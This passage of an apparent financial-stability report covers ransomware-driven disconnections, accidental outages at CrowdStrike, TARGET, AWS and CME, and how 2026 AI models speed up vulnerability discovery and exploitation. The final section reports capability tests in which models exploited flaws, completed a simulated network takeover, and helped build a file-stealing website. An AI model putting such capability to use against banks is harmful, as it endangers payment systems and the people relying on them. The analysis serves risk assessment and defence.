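In all three attacks, an organization deliberately cut a connection. ION shut off its own services, and NPCI disconnected C-Edge. ICBC's unit suspended its links to its clearing firms, and BNY also disconnected the unit electronically.

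Isolating C-Edge was probably an easy decision because it interrupted at most about 1 percent of India's payment volume for a few days. By a rough calculation, if an infection that spread would have stopped all payments for the same length of time, disconnection was worthwhile if the chance of spread was above 1 percent. For a supplier that carried 20 percent of payments, the chance would have to be above 20 percent. An operator would therefore need much stronger evidence to cut off a large supplier, and is unlikely to have it in the first hours of an attack.

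Nobody can be sure that these disconnections prevented anything. The banks that used C-Edge had clean systems afterwards, but that could be because isolation worked or because the ransomware could never have reached them. The harm from disconnecting is easier to see. Kotidis and Schreft point out that taking a supplier's systems offline can be more disruptive than the intruder's time inside them. The Fedwire supplier restored service to many of its customers only on the last day of the outage, which reduced the payments disrupted that day by 62 percent.

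A firm that disconnects a ransomware victim suffers only part of the harm from the outage but would get much of the blame if it let an infection through, so it has a reason to disconnect early and reconnect late. BNY would not reconnect ICBC's unit until a third party attested that it was safe, and one person involved told the Financial Times that the work would be "slow and painful" until then. BNY reduced the harm by continuing to process trades by hand, which kept money and securities moving without a live link between the two firms' computers.

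The victim can take much longer to recover than the market does. ICBC's unit did not bring its books up to date until 1 March 2024, according to Banking Dive, though rebuilding its systems presumably took up much of that time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission brought charges over the records but imposed no fine, crediting the firm's prompt response, which included cutting connections quickly. That gives regulated firms some reason to do the same in a future attack.

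Customers of a smaller bank may have to wait for service to return. In September 2026 Hilltop National Bank in Wyoming found a cyber incident, took its systems offline and closed all its branches (Topping, 2026, *Hilltop National Bank closes Wyoming branches after cybersecurity incident*). Customers could still use cards and cash machines, up to a combined $1,000 a day. A week later seven of its eight offices had reopened, but the website was still down and the bank had given no date for full service (Pape, 2026, *Wyoming bank has been offline a week due to cyber incident*). That limit is enough for a household for a week, but probably not for a business that has to meet a payroll.

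The decision to disconnect is harder when nobody knows which firms are infected. If attackers exploit a flaw in a program that hundreds of banks run, each bank has reason to suspect all the others, and precautionary disconnections could stop more payments than the attack itself. Supervisors have begun to rehearse such decisions in stress tests.

### Attacks on suppliers in 2026

A flaw in one supplier's IT software, of a widely used type, affected several financial firms in 2026. The New York State Department of Financial Services warned banks about the flaw and later acknowledged that it had affected some of the companies it supervises, as *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms* (Pape, 2026) reported in August. This was the closest of the year's incidents to the simultaneous attack that worries regulators, although a vulnerability can affect several firms without stopping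 any of them from operating.

The other supplier incidents differ from the three ransomware cases in what they interrupted. Jack Henry, which runs the core systems that hold banks' accounts, refused to pay a gang called ShinyHunters after a data theft. It said fewer than ten client institutions were affected (Pape, 2026, *Jack Henry refuses to pay extortionists after data theft*). Stolen data can harm customers for years, but a theft does not in itself stop payments.

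TruStage, which sells insurance and other products to US credit unions (banks owned by their members), had a much longer disruption. *CU vendor TruStage faces 14 suits over monthslong outage* (Pape, 2026) reported that the company faced 14 lawsuits in August over an outage that had gone on for months. TruStage claims to serve 93 percent of credit unions, so if an attack caused the outage, it is comparable to ION as a supplier with a very large market share. But an insurer's outage would mostly delay claims and paperwork, which people can wait for longer than they can wait for their wages.

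### How much the record can prove

No cyberattack has yet caused a financial crisis. Banks have suffered many attacks, and Kotidis and Schreft observe that most attacks on the financial system have been contained within hours. This record is strong evidence that an attack on one ordinary bank will not bring down the system.

Attacks that disable a shared supplier or a dealer for days are far rarer. This section covers four, counting the one on the Fedwire supplier. If each had a one-in-five chance of causing a crisis, which would be alarmingly high, there would still be a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) that none of them did. Four attacks without a crisis therefore cannot rule out even a large risk, and none of the four involved a simultaneous attack on several major institutions.

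The public record also doesn't show how close any of these incidents came to something worse, because a near miss, unlike a crisis, might never be reported. The $9 billion debt to BNY became public only because people familiar with it spoke to reporters.

A ransomware gang makes money when a victim pays, and might prefer to avoid the police attention a crisis would bring. But a hostile state trying to cause as much disruption as possible would have little reason to pick a mid-sized broker or a supplier to rural banks.

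Most important, these victims, like the Fedwire supplier's customers, had help from organisations that were still working. C-Edge got its connection back within a day of the public notice because an auditor was free to inspect it. In a simultaneous attack, dozens of suppliers and banks might need the same few forensic firms to certify their systems before anyone would reconnect them, and those that had to wait would stay offline even after fixing their computers.

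## Outages without an attacker: CrowdStrike, TARGET, Amazon Web Services and CME

Accidents have already caused simultaneous failures on a scale that no cyberattack on the financial sector has matched. Between July 2024 and November 2025, a faulty security update crashed millions of computers, the euro area's main payment and securities systems both failed on one day, a software fault disrupted much of Amazon's cloud, and an overheated data centre stopped trading on one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. Each time, many firms lost a shared dependency, meaning a supplier, program or component they all relied on.

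These accidents are close to natural experiments, because a storage unit or cooling tower fails for reasons unrelated to the health of the banks. Most of the financial disruption that follows must therefore come from the outage.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches a company's computers for signs of an intruder. On Windows machines, part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a routine update to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

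The update contained a mistake that CrowdStrike's checks should have caught. It relied on a template with 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon looked for the missing input in memory it should not have read, and Windows crashed. The Hacker News (2024) reported CrowdStrike's conclusion that this mismatch was the most prominent of several shortcomings.

The computers restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows devices were affected, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was under 1 percent of all Windows devices, but it included machines essential to hospitals and airlines.

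CrowdStrike withdrew the file within an hour and a half, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, about 99 percent of the computers running Falcon were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The number online normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete after ten days.

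Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists banking among the affected industries. Nobody seems to have published a count of the affected banks or the payments they missed, so this is the hardest of the four outages to assess for finance.

The CrowdStrike crash came a day after the Swift failure of 18 July. The delayed sterling payments had all settled by the evening of the 18th, so British banks did not have to clear that backlog while repairing crashed computers. The two faults were unrelated and fell on different days only by chance.

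### TARGET, February 2025

The European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks of the euro area run a group of settlement systems called TARGET Services. One of them, T2, moves large payments between banks, and another, T2S, settles securities trades. In 2025 T2 settled about €1.9 trillion on an average day, and T2S about €1.1 trillion, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*.

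On 27 February 2025 a component of TARGET's storage hardware failed, and so did the mechanism that should have taken over. The manufacturer told the ECB that it had never seen both fail together. T2S began having problems at 08:07 and T2 at 10:15, according to *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), a statement by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

TARGET has a second site for such emergencies, but the central banks first blamed the database that the two systems share, and switching sites would have copied a database fault across. Staff therefore searched transactions for an error that did not exist, according to Reuters' reconstruction of the day, *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (TimesLIVE, 2025). They found the defective hardware in the afternoon and began moving to the second site shortly before 4 p.m. Settlement resumed at 6 p.m.

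Deciding that it was safe to switch sites thus took most of the working day, and the switch itself took about two hours. Based on these times, T2S was down for about ten hours and T2 for about eight. The ECB's annual report reverses the two figures, which looks like a mistake.

The central banks opened their contingency system, ECONS II, at 11:30 for critical payments such as margin calls and foreign-currency transactions. Participants had to enter each payment by hand, and only a few dozen went through, roughly 0.01% of the about 431,000 payments that T2 handles on an average day. The share by value may have been much higher, because the payments that qualified tend to be large. Settling them helped keep the trouble from spreading to clearing houses and other currencies.

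Because T2S was down at the same time, some banks also had difficulty delivering the securities they pledge for central-bank loans.

The central banks kept settlement open until midnight to finish the day's work. The cut-off for securities trades in Danish krone, which T2S also settles, moved from 16:00 to 22:00, according to *T2S* (2025), a notice from Clearstream, one of Europe's large securities depositories. Staff worked into the early hours to clear most of the queue.

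Some payments still settled too late for banks to process them in time on Friday. More than 15,000 people in Greece, most of them elderly and poor, received their welfare payments late. Many people in Austria also received their wages and pensions late. A Dutch broker told Reuters that some clients had paid interest on borrowed money that never reached them.

Securities trades took longer to sort out. Depositories could not send their customers reports for Thursday until early Friday, and ESMA said the customers' late reconciliation caused more trades to fail over the following days. Failures also spread to other currencies, because the international depositories were missing cash and securities they expected from T2S. ESMA said firms should not pay the usual penalties for trades that failed on 27 and 28 February.

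The ECB's review produced 20 corrective actions, most of them complete by the end of 2025. But T2 has since failed again, on a smaller scale. On 24 November 2025 a software release changed how the system formatted a log, and the new version used so much processing power that T2's business day closed late and the next one started more than three and a half hours late. In 2026 T2 failed on 29 June and again on 6 July, the second time for under an hour. PYMNTS's *Europe's Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week* reports that the ECB blamed a single software update for both. Routine changes caused all three later failures, and hurried patching risks causing more.

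The Bank of England's payment system had a six-hour fault in August 2023, nearly as long as the T2 outage. Adrian and colleagues cite both as cases in which operational problems spread to core markets. That seems too strong for the British fault, which was over by lunchtime, whereas T2 resumed only near the end of the normal business day.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies from groups of data centres that it calls regions. Its Northern Virginia region began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday 19 October 2025, which was 7:48 a.m. on Monday in London. All services had recovered about fourteen and a half hours later, except some data-analysis systems that took until the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

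The outage began in the directory that computers use to look up one another's addresses. A planning program regularly drew up lists of working addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend, and three independent copies of an installation program put the latest list into the directory. That night one copy ran unusually slowly and wrote an old list over a newer one. Another copy, which had just installed the newest list, was deleting outdated ones and deleted the old list that was now in use. This left the directory entry for DynamoDB empty, and the automatic system could not repair it.

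Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the entry by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, but the rest of the recovery took almost twelve more hours. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost track of them. When it tried to register them all again, the attempts took so long that they expired and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. A backlog of network settings remained, which made healthy equipment fail its automatic health checks, so the software removed some of that equipment from service.

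Virtual servers that were already running kept working. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could use those, although the copies fell out of sync with the data in Virginia. Customers could not open support requests for almost three hours. The support centre had switched to another region as planned, but a faulty check on account details then locked legitimate customers out.

AWS did not name the customers it affected. Press reports at the time listed Lloyds Bank and Halifax in Britain, and the trading apps Robinhood and Coinbase in the United States. Some people could not log in or trade for part of a day, but there were no reports that the outage stopped a central bank's settlement system.

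### CME, November 2025

CME Group runs markets in futures, contracts that fix a price now for a trade on a later date. Investors use them to protect themselves against changes in interest rates, share prices or the price of oil. CME averaged more than 26 million derivatives contracts a day in October 2025. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reported that CME halted trading at 9:41 p.m. New York time on 27 November, Thanksgiving Day. The halt lasted more than ten hours.

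CME's main computers are in a data centre near Chicago that it sold to CyrusOne in 2016 and now rents. Workers there had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). This overloaded the cooling system, and CME said the first repairs made the problem worse. Temperatures inside passed 38°C.

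CME has a backup data centre near New York but chose not to switch to it, because the information it had pointed to a short outage. CyrusOne had first told clients about emerging problems at 4:19 a.m. Chicago time that day, more than sixteen hours before the halt, judging by the time given in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025).

The halt covered much of the Asian trading day and the London morning. Gold prices moved erratically, and a London fund manager found trading in US government bonds thinner and more expensive than usual. Investors who needed to move positions from one contract to the next before month-end had to wait. CME also publishes Term SOFR, an interest rate used in many loan contracts, and its first update came more than eight hours after the halt, according to The DESK's *CME Group outage boosts FMX's case, BofA says*.

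Some market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell, held back after the restart until they were sure the fault was fixed. Insurance Journal reported that trading had opened normally by Sunday evening and that CyrusOne had added backup cooling.

### Backups that came too late

| | CrowdStrike | TARGET | AWS | CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions that lost a service at once | Owners of 8.5 million computers, including banks | All users of T2 and T2S | Unknown; several banks and trading apps | All traders on CME's markets |
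| Duration against the settlement deadline | Hours to ten days; no known missed deadline | 8 to 10 hours; deadline moved to midnight, some wages late | 14.5 hours, covering the London business day; no known missed deadline | Over 10 hours, mostly overnight in New York |
| Substitute | Repair by hand | ECONS II, for a few dozen payments; a second site, after a long delay | Copies in other regions, for customers that had them | A backup site that CME did not use; few rival markets |
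| Losses or withdrawals elsewhere | None known | Failed trades in other currencies; interest charges | None known | Thin trading in government bonds; no known failures of firms |

TARGET and CME both had a second site and did not use it in time. The central banks feared that switching would spread the damage, while CME expected the outage to end before switching was worthwhile. Both decisions were defensible on the information available that day, since switching too readily sometimes turns a twenty-minute fault into a day of confusion. But the decision depends on diagnosing the fault correctly, and diagnoses made in the early hours of an outage are often wrong.

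A futures market is useful because other traders are already there, so a rival exchange cannot replace it overnight, even though CME's customers could in theory have traded elsewhere. A broker quoted by Doherty and colleagues said the main products had few alternative venues. The problem is more extreme for T2, because only a central bank can settle payments in its own money.

### Why none of them became a crisis

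Technology failures are common in finance. EU supervisors counted 3,383 major incidents at financial firms in 2025, according to FOW (2026). About a third affected more than one country, and about 8 percent affected more than ten. According to the supervisors' review, excerpted by NoCash, the direct effects on customers and transactions were generally limited. The count probably includes some outages many times, since each firm reports its own incident.

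Even the four large outages ended without a bank run or the failure of a firm. The public learned quickly that nobody had attacked. On the day of the TARGET outage, the ECB ruled out foul play and blamed a hardware defect, according to Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025). If loss of confidence is the likeliest route from an outage to a crisis, as the Bank of England believes, then a mundane explanation on the first day can do a lot to prevent one, because depositors have no reason to move their savings over a broken storage unit in a central bank's data centre.

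Technicians could also fully reverse the faults by deleting a bad file, restoring a directory entry, replacing a component or cooling a room. They did not have to wonder whether the fault they had found concealed another.

Most importantly, T2 still had each bank's balance and a queue of unsettled payments when it came back, so the central banks could carry on from where they had stopped. The next day, Clearstream (2025) warned that T2S might be showing the wrong status for a small share of its instructions. Staff could check those one by one because the rest were reliable.

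Keeping T2 open until midnight worked because the central banks could expect the queue to clear by then. The remedy was imperfect, as some wages in Greece and Austria still arrived late. The ECB has since set 22:00 as the latest appropriate cut-off, according to *Operational matters* (Körner, 2026), so a similar outage today might leave two hours less to recover on the same day.

Cash also did not pile up at one affected bank, as it does in the American simulations, because nobody could send or receive payments while T2 was down. In the earlier example, banks A, B and C would each still hold 10 and could settle all 90 of their debts once T2 restarted. A complete stop can therefore harm banks less than a partial one, at least for a few hours. But it does not help with debts that fall due outside the system, which is how the shortage reached the international depositories.

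The timing was also lucky. CME's halt fell on the quietest night of the American trading year. The TARGET outage struck on a Thursday, the day before many public employees, pensioners and welfare recipients were due their month-end payments. If it had lasted into Friday, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers with money that had not arrived, the economist Alistair Milne told Reuters. Doing so would have meant lending to customers on trust, and some banks might have refused.

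### What an attacker would change

We can learn from the accidents how far trouble can spread from a shared dependency, but little about how easily an attacker could cause it. CrowdStrike's own staff had the authority to send a file to every customer. An intruder would have to steal that authority first, and CrowdStrike and its customers have strong reasons to prevent that. Still, hostile groups could see from the outage where to look. Hans de Vries, the chief operating officer of the EU's cybersecurity agency, called it "an interesting lesson for the bad guys", according to SC Media UK. An outage caused by an attacker would differ from an accident in four ways.

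An attacker can choose when to strike. If a settlement system fails by accident on a random business day, the chance that it is the last one of the month is about one in twenty, but an attacker could wait for that day. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that an intruder who had studied a US bank's payments could do about 25 percent more damage by choosing the day. An attacker could also wait for a market panic, when investors most need futures to protect themselves, or disable two systems together, as nearly happened by chance with Swift and CrowdStrike. Waiting is risky, because defenders may find the intruder first.

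During the TARGET outage on 27 February 2025, the central banks feared that their database was damaged and that the second site would copy the damage. The database was not damaged, but an attacker could cause such damage deliberately. Because a second site holds the same records, it can take over when machines fail but offers little protection when the records are false.

To recover, the central banks would have to find the last sound copy of the ledger and rebuild everything after it. If payments arrive evenly and that copy dates from halfway through the day, T2 would have lost more than 200,000 payments worth nearly €1 trillion, and many recipients would already have spent the money. The banks keep their own records of payments sent and received, so the central banks could probably reconstruct the ledger. But 951 institutions had direct accounts for these payments at the end of 2025, and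 reconciling their records would take much longer than the two hours that switching sites took.

Small errors in prices or balances would be worse than large ones because they are harder to notice. In June 2024 a faulty software update led the New York Stock Exchange to display trades at 99 percent below the normal price and to halt about 40 stocks by mistake (Advisor Perspectives, *Frustration, Confusion Ripple Across Markets on CME Outage*, 2025). Those prices were obviously wrong. If an attacker shifted prices or balances by 1 percent, days might pass before anyone noticed, and every trade and margin call in the meantime would be based on the wrong figures.

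An accidental outage ends when somebody repairs the fault, but an attacker who still had access could strike again by a different route. CrowdStrike said that the same failure could not happen again, and CyrusOne brought in more cooling equipment. T2's two failures in the summer of 2026 came closest to a repeat, and the ECB could trace both to one update and correct it. The AWS outage suggests that a second attack would do the most damage during recovery, when backlogs are large and engineers have already switched off some of the automatic safeguards.

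Each new strike would also make the previous announcement of recovery look false. Market makers hesitated to return to CME even after its cooling fault had ended, and they would have much more reason to stay away from an exchange that had reopened and then failed again.

**Doubt about whether systems are clean.** Once a technician had deleted CrowdStrike's faulty file, everyone could agree that the computer was safe, but nobody can be as sure after an intrusion. BNY refused to reconnect even one mid-sized dealer, ICBC's American unit, until an outside firm attested that it was safe. If someone had broken into T2, the central banks would have had to convince themselves, and then banks across the euro area, that the intruder was gone from both sites and that the balances were right.

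In the accident, T2 reopened 45 minutes after it finished moving to the second site. If the central banks had needed just one more day for checks, the outage would have lasted through the month-end payday, and extending Thursday's deadline could not have prevented that.

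## Frontier AI models and the shrinking time to patch

An outsider who wanted to crash millions of computers, as CrowdStrike did by accident, would first need a vulnerability (a flaw in software) and then an exploit (a working way to abuse the flaw). The ESRB notes that finding critical flaws used to take highly skilled specialists a long time. Few people had these skills, which limited how many attacks could happen at once. In 2026, AI companies announced models that could do much of this work themselves.

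### What the models of 2026 can do

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and released it only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. In the company's own tests, Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, Mythos succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for the previous best model. Adrian and colleagues, who collected these results, add that Mythos got full marks on another standard test, so that test is no longer useful for comparing strong models.

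Anthropic said it had not trained Mythos to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Other companies could therefore expect their own models to gain the ability as they improved. Within weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which has similar skills.

In one test, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave both models 95 short tasks. Each task required the model to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. At the hardest of four levels, Mythos solved 68.6 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent, according to *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

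AISI's longer test simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from first exploration to complete control. A person would need about 20 hours to finish it. Models released at the end of 2025 completed about 11 steps on average. In April 2026 Mythos became the first model to complete all 32, and GPT-5.5 soon did the same. Each of these two models took over the network in only some of its ten attempts.

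Small gains in reliability could explain much of this jump. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time and cannot retry, it finishes all 32 steps in about 3 percent of attempts. At 97 percent per step, it finishes in 38 percent of attempts, and at 99 percent, in 72 percent. Real models can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, but small gains at each step can still greatly increase how often a model finishes.

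Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their strongest cyber models, and by July Anthropic had suspended access to its latest ones, citing US export controls. Such restrictions help only until someone else builds an equally good model. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn et al., 2026), a special feature in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review*, estimated how long other developers took to catch up. Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests four months after its release, while only the most advanced models could pass harder ones, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

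Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, modify them and run them privately. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that one of them, GLM-5.3, has reached the level of Mythos. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited in Firefox. An attacker would still have to lure people to the site, and Lambert stresses that an exploit is only one stage of an attack.

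### The patching race

A patch is an update that removes a vulnerability. Suppose a researcher finds a serious flaw in a program that 200 banks use. By custom, she tells the program's maker privately and waits before publishing, often for as long as 90 days if the flaw is severe. This protects the banks only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. That was reasonably likely when finding such a flaw took an expert months of work, but it is less likely if a stranger can run the same AI model on the same program and find the flaw the next day.

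The maker then writes and tests a patch, and AI helps a lot with both. Aldasoro and colleagues show that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos. But the people who maintain open-source software, which banks also use heavily, often cannot keep up with the rate at which vulnerabilities are discovered.

When a software maker releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. They used to need considerable time to turn that knowledge into a working exploit and adapt it to a particular target. The ESRB reports that current AI models can cut the whole process to well under a day, and that the gap between the first attack and widespread automated attacks has shrunk from weeks to hours.

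Meanwhile, each of the 200 banks has to decide whether the flaw affects it, test the patch, approve the change and install it. Regulators require much of this procedure because careless changes cause outages. Some banks must also wait for a supplier to act, and some run old systems that are hard to update. AI can speed up the testing, but deployment has probably sped up less than any other step.

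If a bank needs five days to install a patch and attackers need three weeks to exploit the flaw, the bank has 16 days to spare. If attackers need one day, the bank is exposed for four days even if it starts patching immediately. It can either switch off the affected service for those four days or keep it running and watch for intruders.

Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner in practice. Adrian and colleagues chart figures from the website Zero Day Clock on time to exploit, the time between a flaw's public disclosure and its first confirmed use in an attack. The average has shortened markedly since 2018, and attackers have used a growing share of the exploited flaws on or before the day of disclosure.

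The real trend may be less steep than the chart shows. If the chart groups flaws by the year they were disclosed, it includes a 2018 flaw that attackers first used five years later, but a 2026 flaw only if they used it within months. The recent averages would then be too low, because slow cases from recent years have not had time to appear.

CrowdStrike found that the average time intruders took to move from the first computer they entered to others on the same network fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025. The vast majority of attacks it detected involved no malicious software, because the intruders moved through authorised routes and trusted systems. Faster patching would do little to stop intruders who already have a valid login.

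### When too many flaws are urgent

Banks cannot patch everything at once, so they rank vulnerabilities by severity, likelihood of attack and potential damage. They fix the worst quickly and leave the rest for later. This risk-based approach works as long as only a few flaws are urgent at a time.

Public databases score flaws out of ten and class those scoring nine or more as critical. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about seven new critical flaws a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. They warn that the count also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. The 2026 figure covers only seven weeks, although Lambert still described an exponential rise at the end of October.

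When the rate of new flaws doubles, the number left open can much more than double. Suppose that one critical flaw in ten affects a particular bank, so that its workload rises from one a day to two. If its staff can deal with three every two days, they had no backlog before. Now the backlog grows by one every two days, and after 100 days the bank has 50 critical flaws waiting.

More flaws will emerge as people check each of the 23,019 possible vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used Mythos to identify in open-source software by 22 May, though some will turn out to be harmless. The figure comes from a letter by the governor of the Bank of England to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Bailey, 2026).

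The ranking is also becoming less reliable. The ESRB points out that models can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. A bank that leaves minor flaws for later may therefore leave open the combination an attacker needs.

Banks can respond by patching faster, but that can cause outages. If a bank installs one important patch a day and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious outage, the bank has a 31 percent chance of at least one such outage over a year. With two patches a day, the chance is 52 percent. If haste also doubles the risk from each patch, it reaches 77 percent. These failure rates are invented, but some increase in outage risk is hard to avoid unless testing improves too.

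Malicious acts account for a relatively small share of major incidents at euro area banks, and about one in five cyber incidents begins at an outside provider, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Software changes already cause outages, as they did at T2, so having more flaws to patch would cause more of them. Bailey told the committee that the volume of patching could become a source of systemic risk even without any malicious use, because suppliers and firms would make more mistakes across connected systems.

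A faulty patch for a shared program would also take down 200 banks' systems together if they all installed it on the same night, as a faulty update did to CrowdStrike's customers. Banks could reduce this risk by installing patches at different times, but the last bank to install one would then be the easiest target.

Many banks are poorly prepared for a heavier workload. Walker (2026) reports in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest annual review found weaknesses in cyber and IT risk at 92 percent of the lenders it covered and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. Earlier in the year, the ECB had called in major lenders to press them to improve their IT security faster. It also planned to encourage American banks with access to Mythos to share their findings with European banks without access, according to FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders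 to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks*.

### Scale rather than new kinds of attack

Criminals have exploited software flaws and stolen passwords for decades. Adrian and colleagues see the main danger in the scale of these attacks, not in a new technique that nobody knows how to stop.

The number of banks hit at once matters more than the total number of attacks. Suppose 20 banks each have a 5 percent chance of suffering a successful attack in any month. If the attacks are independent, an average of one bank is hit each month, and the chance that five or more are hit in the same month is only about 0.3 percent. If the banks instead all use one program, and there is a 5 percent chance each month that attackers exploit a flaw in it at all 20, the average is still one bank a month, but all 20 are hit together about once every 20 months.

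Incident counts would look the same in both cases. Most of the contained attacks resembled the first case, so their long record offers only limited reassurance.

AI could also expose software that had been safe partly because it was obscure. Adrian and colleagues point out that models can read old or specialised code in programming languages that few human attackers know. Banks run a lot of this code, and the people who wrote it have often retired.

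Firms also have too little incentive to look for flaws in the programs they share. A bank that finds one bears the whole cost of the search, while other users get most of the benefit. Aldasoro and colleagues see this as the economic case for authorities to coordinate the search and the sharing of results.

If the attack techniques are familiar, familiar defences still work, such as dividing a network so that an intruder cannot reach all of it and keeping clean backups. But these defences would not shorten the wait for forensic firms if many banks were hit at once.

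### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Wendelborn and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage, at least in the near term, because AI cuts attackers' costs and raises defenders' costs. Attackers can use cheap Chinese models for bulk work that does not need the best ones. Banks have to pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on how they use them, and work through slower decision-making. Aldasoro and colleagues add that defenders have long had to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in.

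According to the BIS bulletin, a full attack costs roughly $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos, about a fifth as much on models such as GPT-5.5, and as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest models. Such an attack uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

These prices are per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds, so a $50 model saves an attacker nothing if it cannot finish a difficult attack. If one Mythos attempt in five succeeded, each success would cost $25,000 to $50,000, far less than the $13.5 million that thieves took from Cosmos Bank in 2018. That price would deter a casual attacker but not a professional gang, provided that the models work as well against real banks as they do in simulations.

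Bailey doubts that they do. His letter of July 2026 listed four limits on attackers: the models struggle to work reliably in demanding real conditions, they struggle to stay hidden, they are costly to use at scale, and their makers allowed only trusted partners to use the most powerful versions. He warned that none of these limits would necessarily last.

Restricted access has weakened fastest as an obstacle, because open-weight models can now do at least the simpler tasks. Cost is a modest obstacle, for the reasons above. Reliability and covertness look more durable, but they protect against different things. An attacker must stay hidden for months to corrupt a bank's records and backups, as in the ESRB's Bank Y scenario, but has no need to hide after starting an attack that uses a shared flaw to knock many banks offline for a day. A model that is good at hacking but bad at hiding could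 therefore cause widespread outages well before it could corrupt records and backups.

Defenders gain from the same models. Bailey wrote that people seemed to have used them mainly to find and repair flaws. A patch removes a flaw for everyone who installs it, and the number of old flaws is finite, even if programmers keep adding new ones. The ESRB expects defence to benefit more than attack in the longer term, as it has from earlier technologies. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) also expects AI to strengthen defence and shorten reaction times, as well as help attackers.

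Shares in several cybersecurity firms fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos, although greater cyber risk should increase demand for their products. Aldasoro and colleagues note that many observers thought investors expected those products to become obsolete. Investors may also have expected companies to defend themselves better with AI and buy less protection.

The disagreement is partly about timing. More than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have warned of a "limited window" to prepare, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. This warning is compatible with the ESRB's view that defenders eventually win. The benefits also reach some defenders sooner than others. Firefox's maker controls its own code and can send fixes straight to users' computers. A bank that runs hundreds of programs from other companies has to wait for each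 company's fixes and then test them. The bank is likely to be among the last defenders to benefit, even though it is also likely to be targeted early.

Counts of attacks so far provide little evidence of what has happened. Wendelborn and colleagues used a database of publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure, which leaves out many ransomware attacks for profit. Its compilers also broadened their criteria in February 2023, which may explain part of the later rise in recorded attacks. The case for an attacker's advantage therefore rests mainly on tests and prices.

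### PHP2Shell, October 2026

A leak in October 2026 tested both sides of this argument. Researchers had used AI to help find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that underpins an estimated 70 percent of websites, and word got out before a fix was ready. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run malicious code on a website's server without logging in.

One of the decoy servers Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw on 17 October, according to Amazon's account in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). PHP's developers released emergency updates four days later, on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that several security companies had seen attempts by then. Mass attempts began shortly after the release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*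 (Arghire, 2026). By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts.

Fear of an attack caused more visible damage than the attacks themselves. Security advisers suggested that site owners consider going offline until they could install the patch. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). Japanese banks also went offline (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*), presumably as a precaution, since Japanese officials knew of no successful attack.

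| | PHP2Shell |
|---|---|
| Institutions that lost a service at once | Japanese banks and many websites, mostly by choice; total unknown |
| Duration against the settlement deadline | Length of the banks' outages unclear; no known missed deadline |
| Substitute | Probably branches, cash machines and telephone banking |
| Losses or withdrawals elsewhere | None known |

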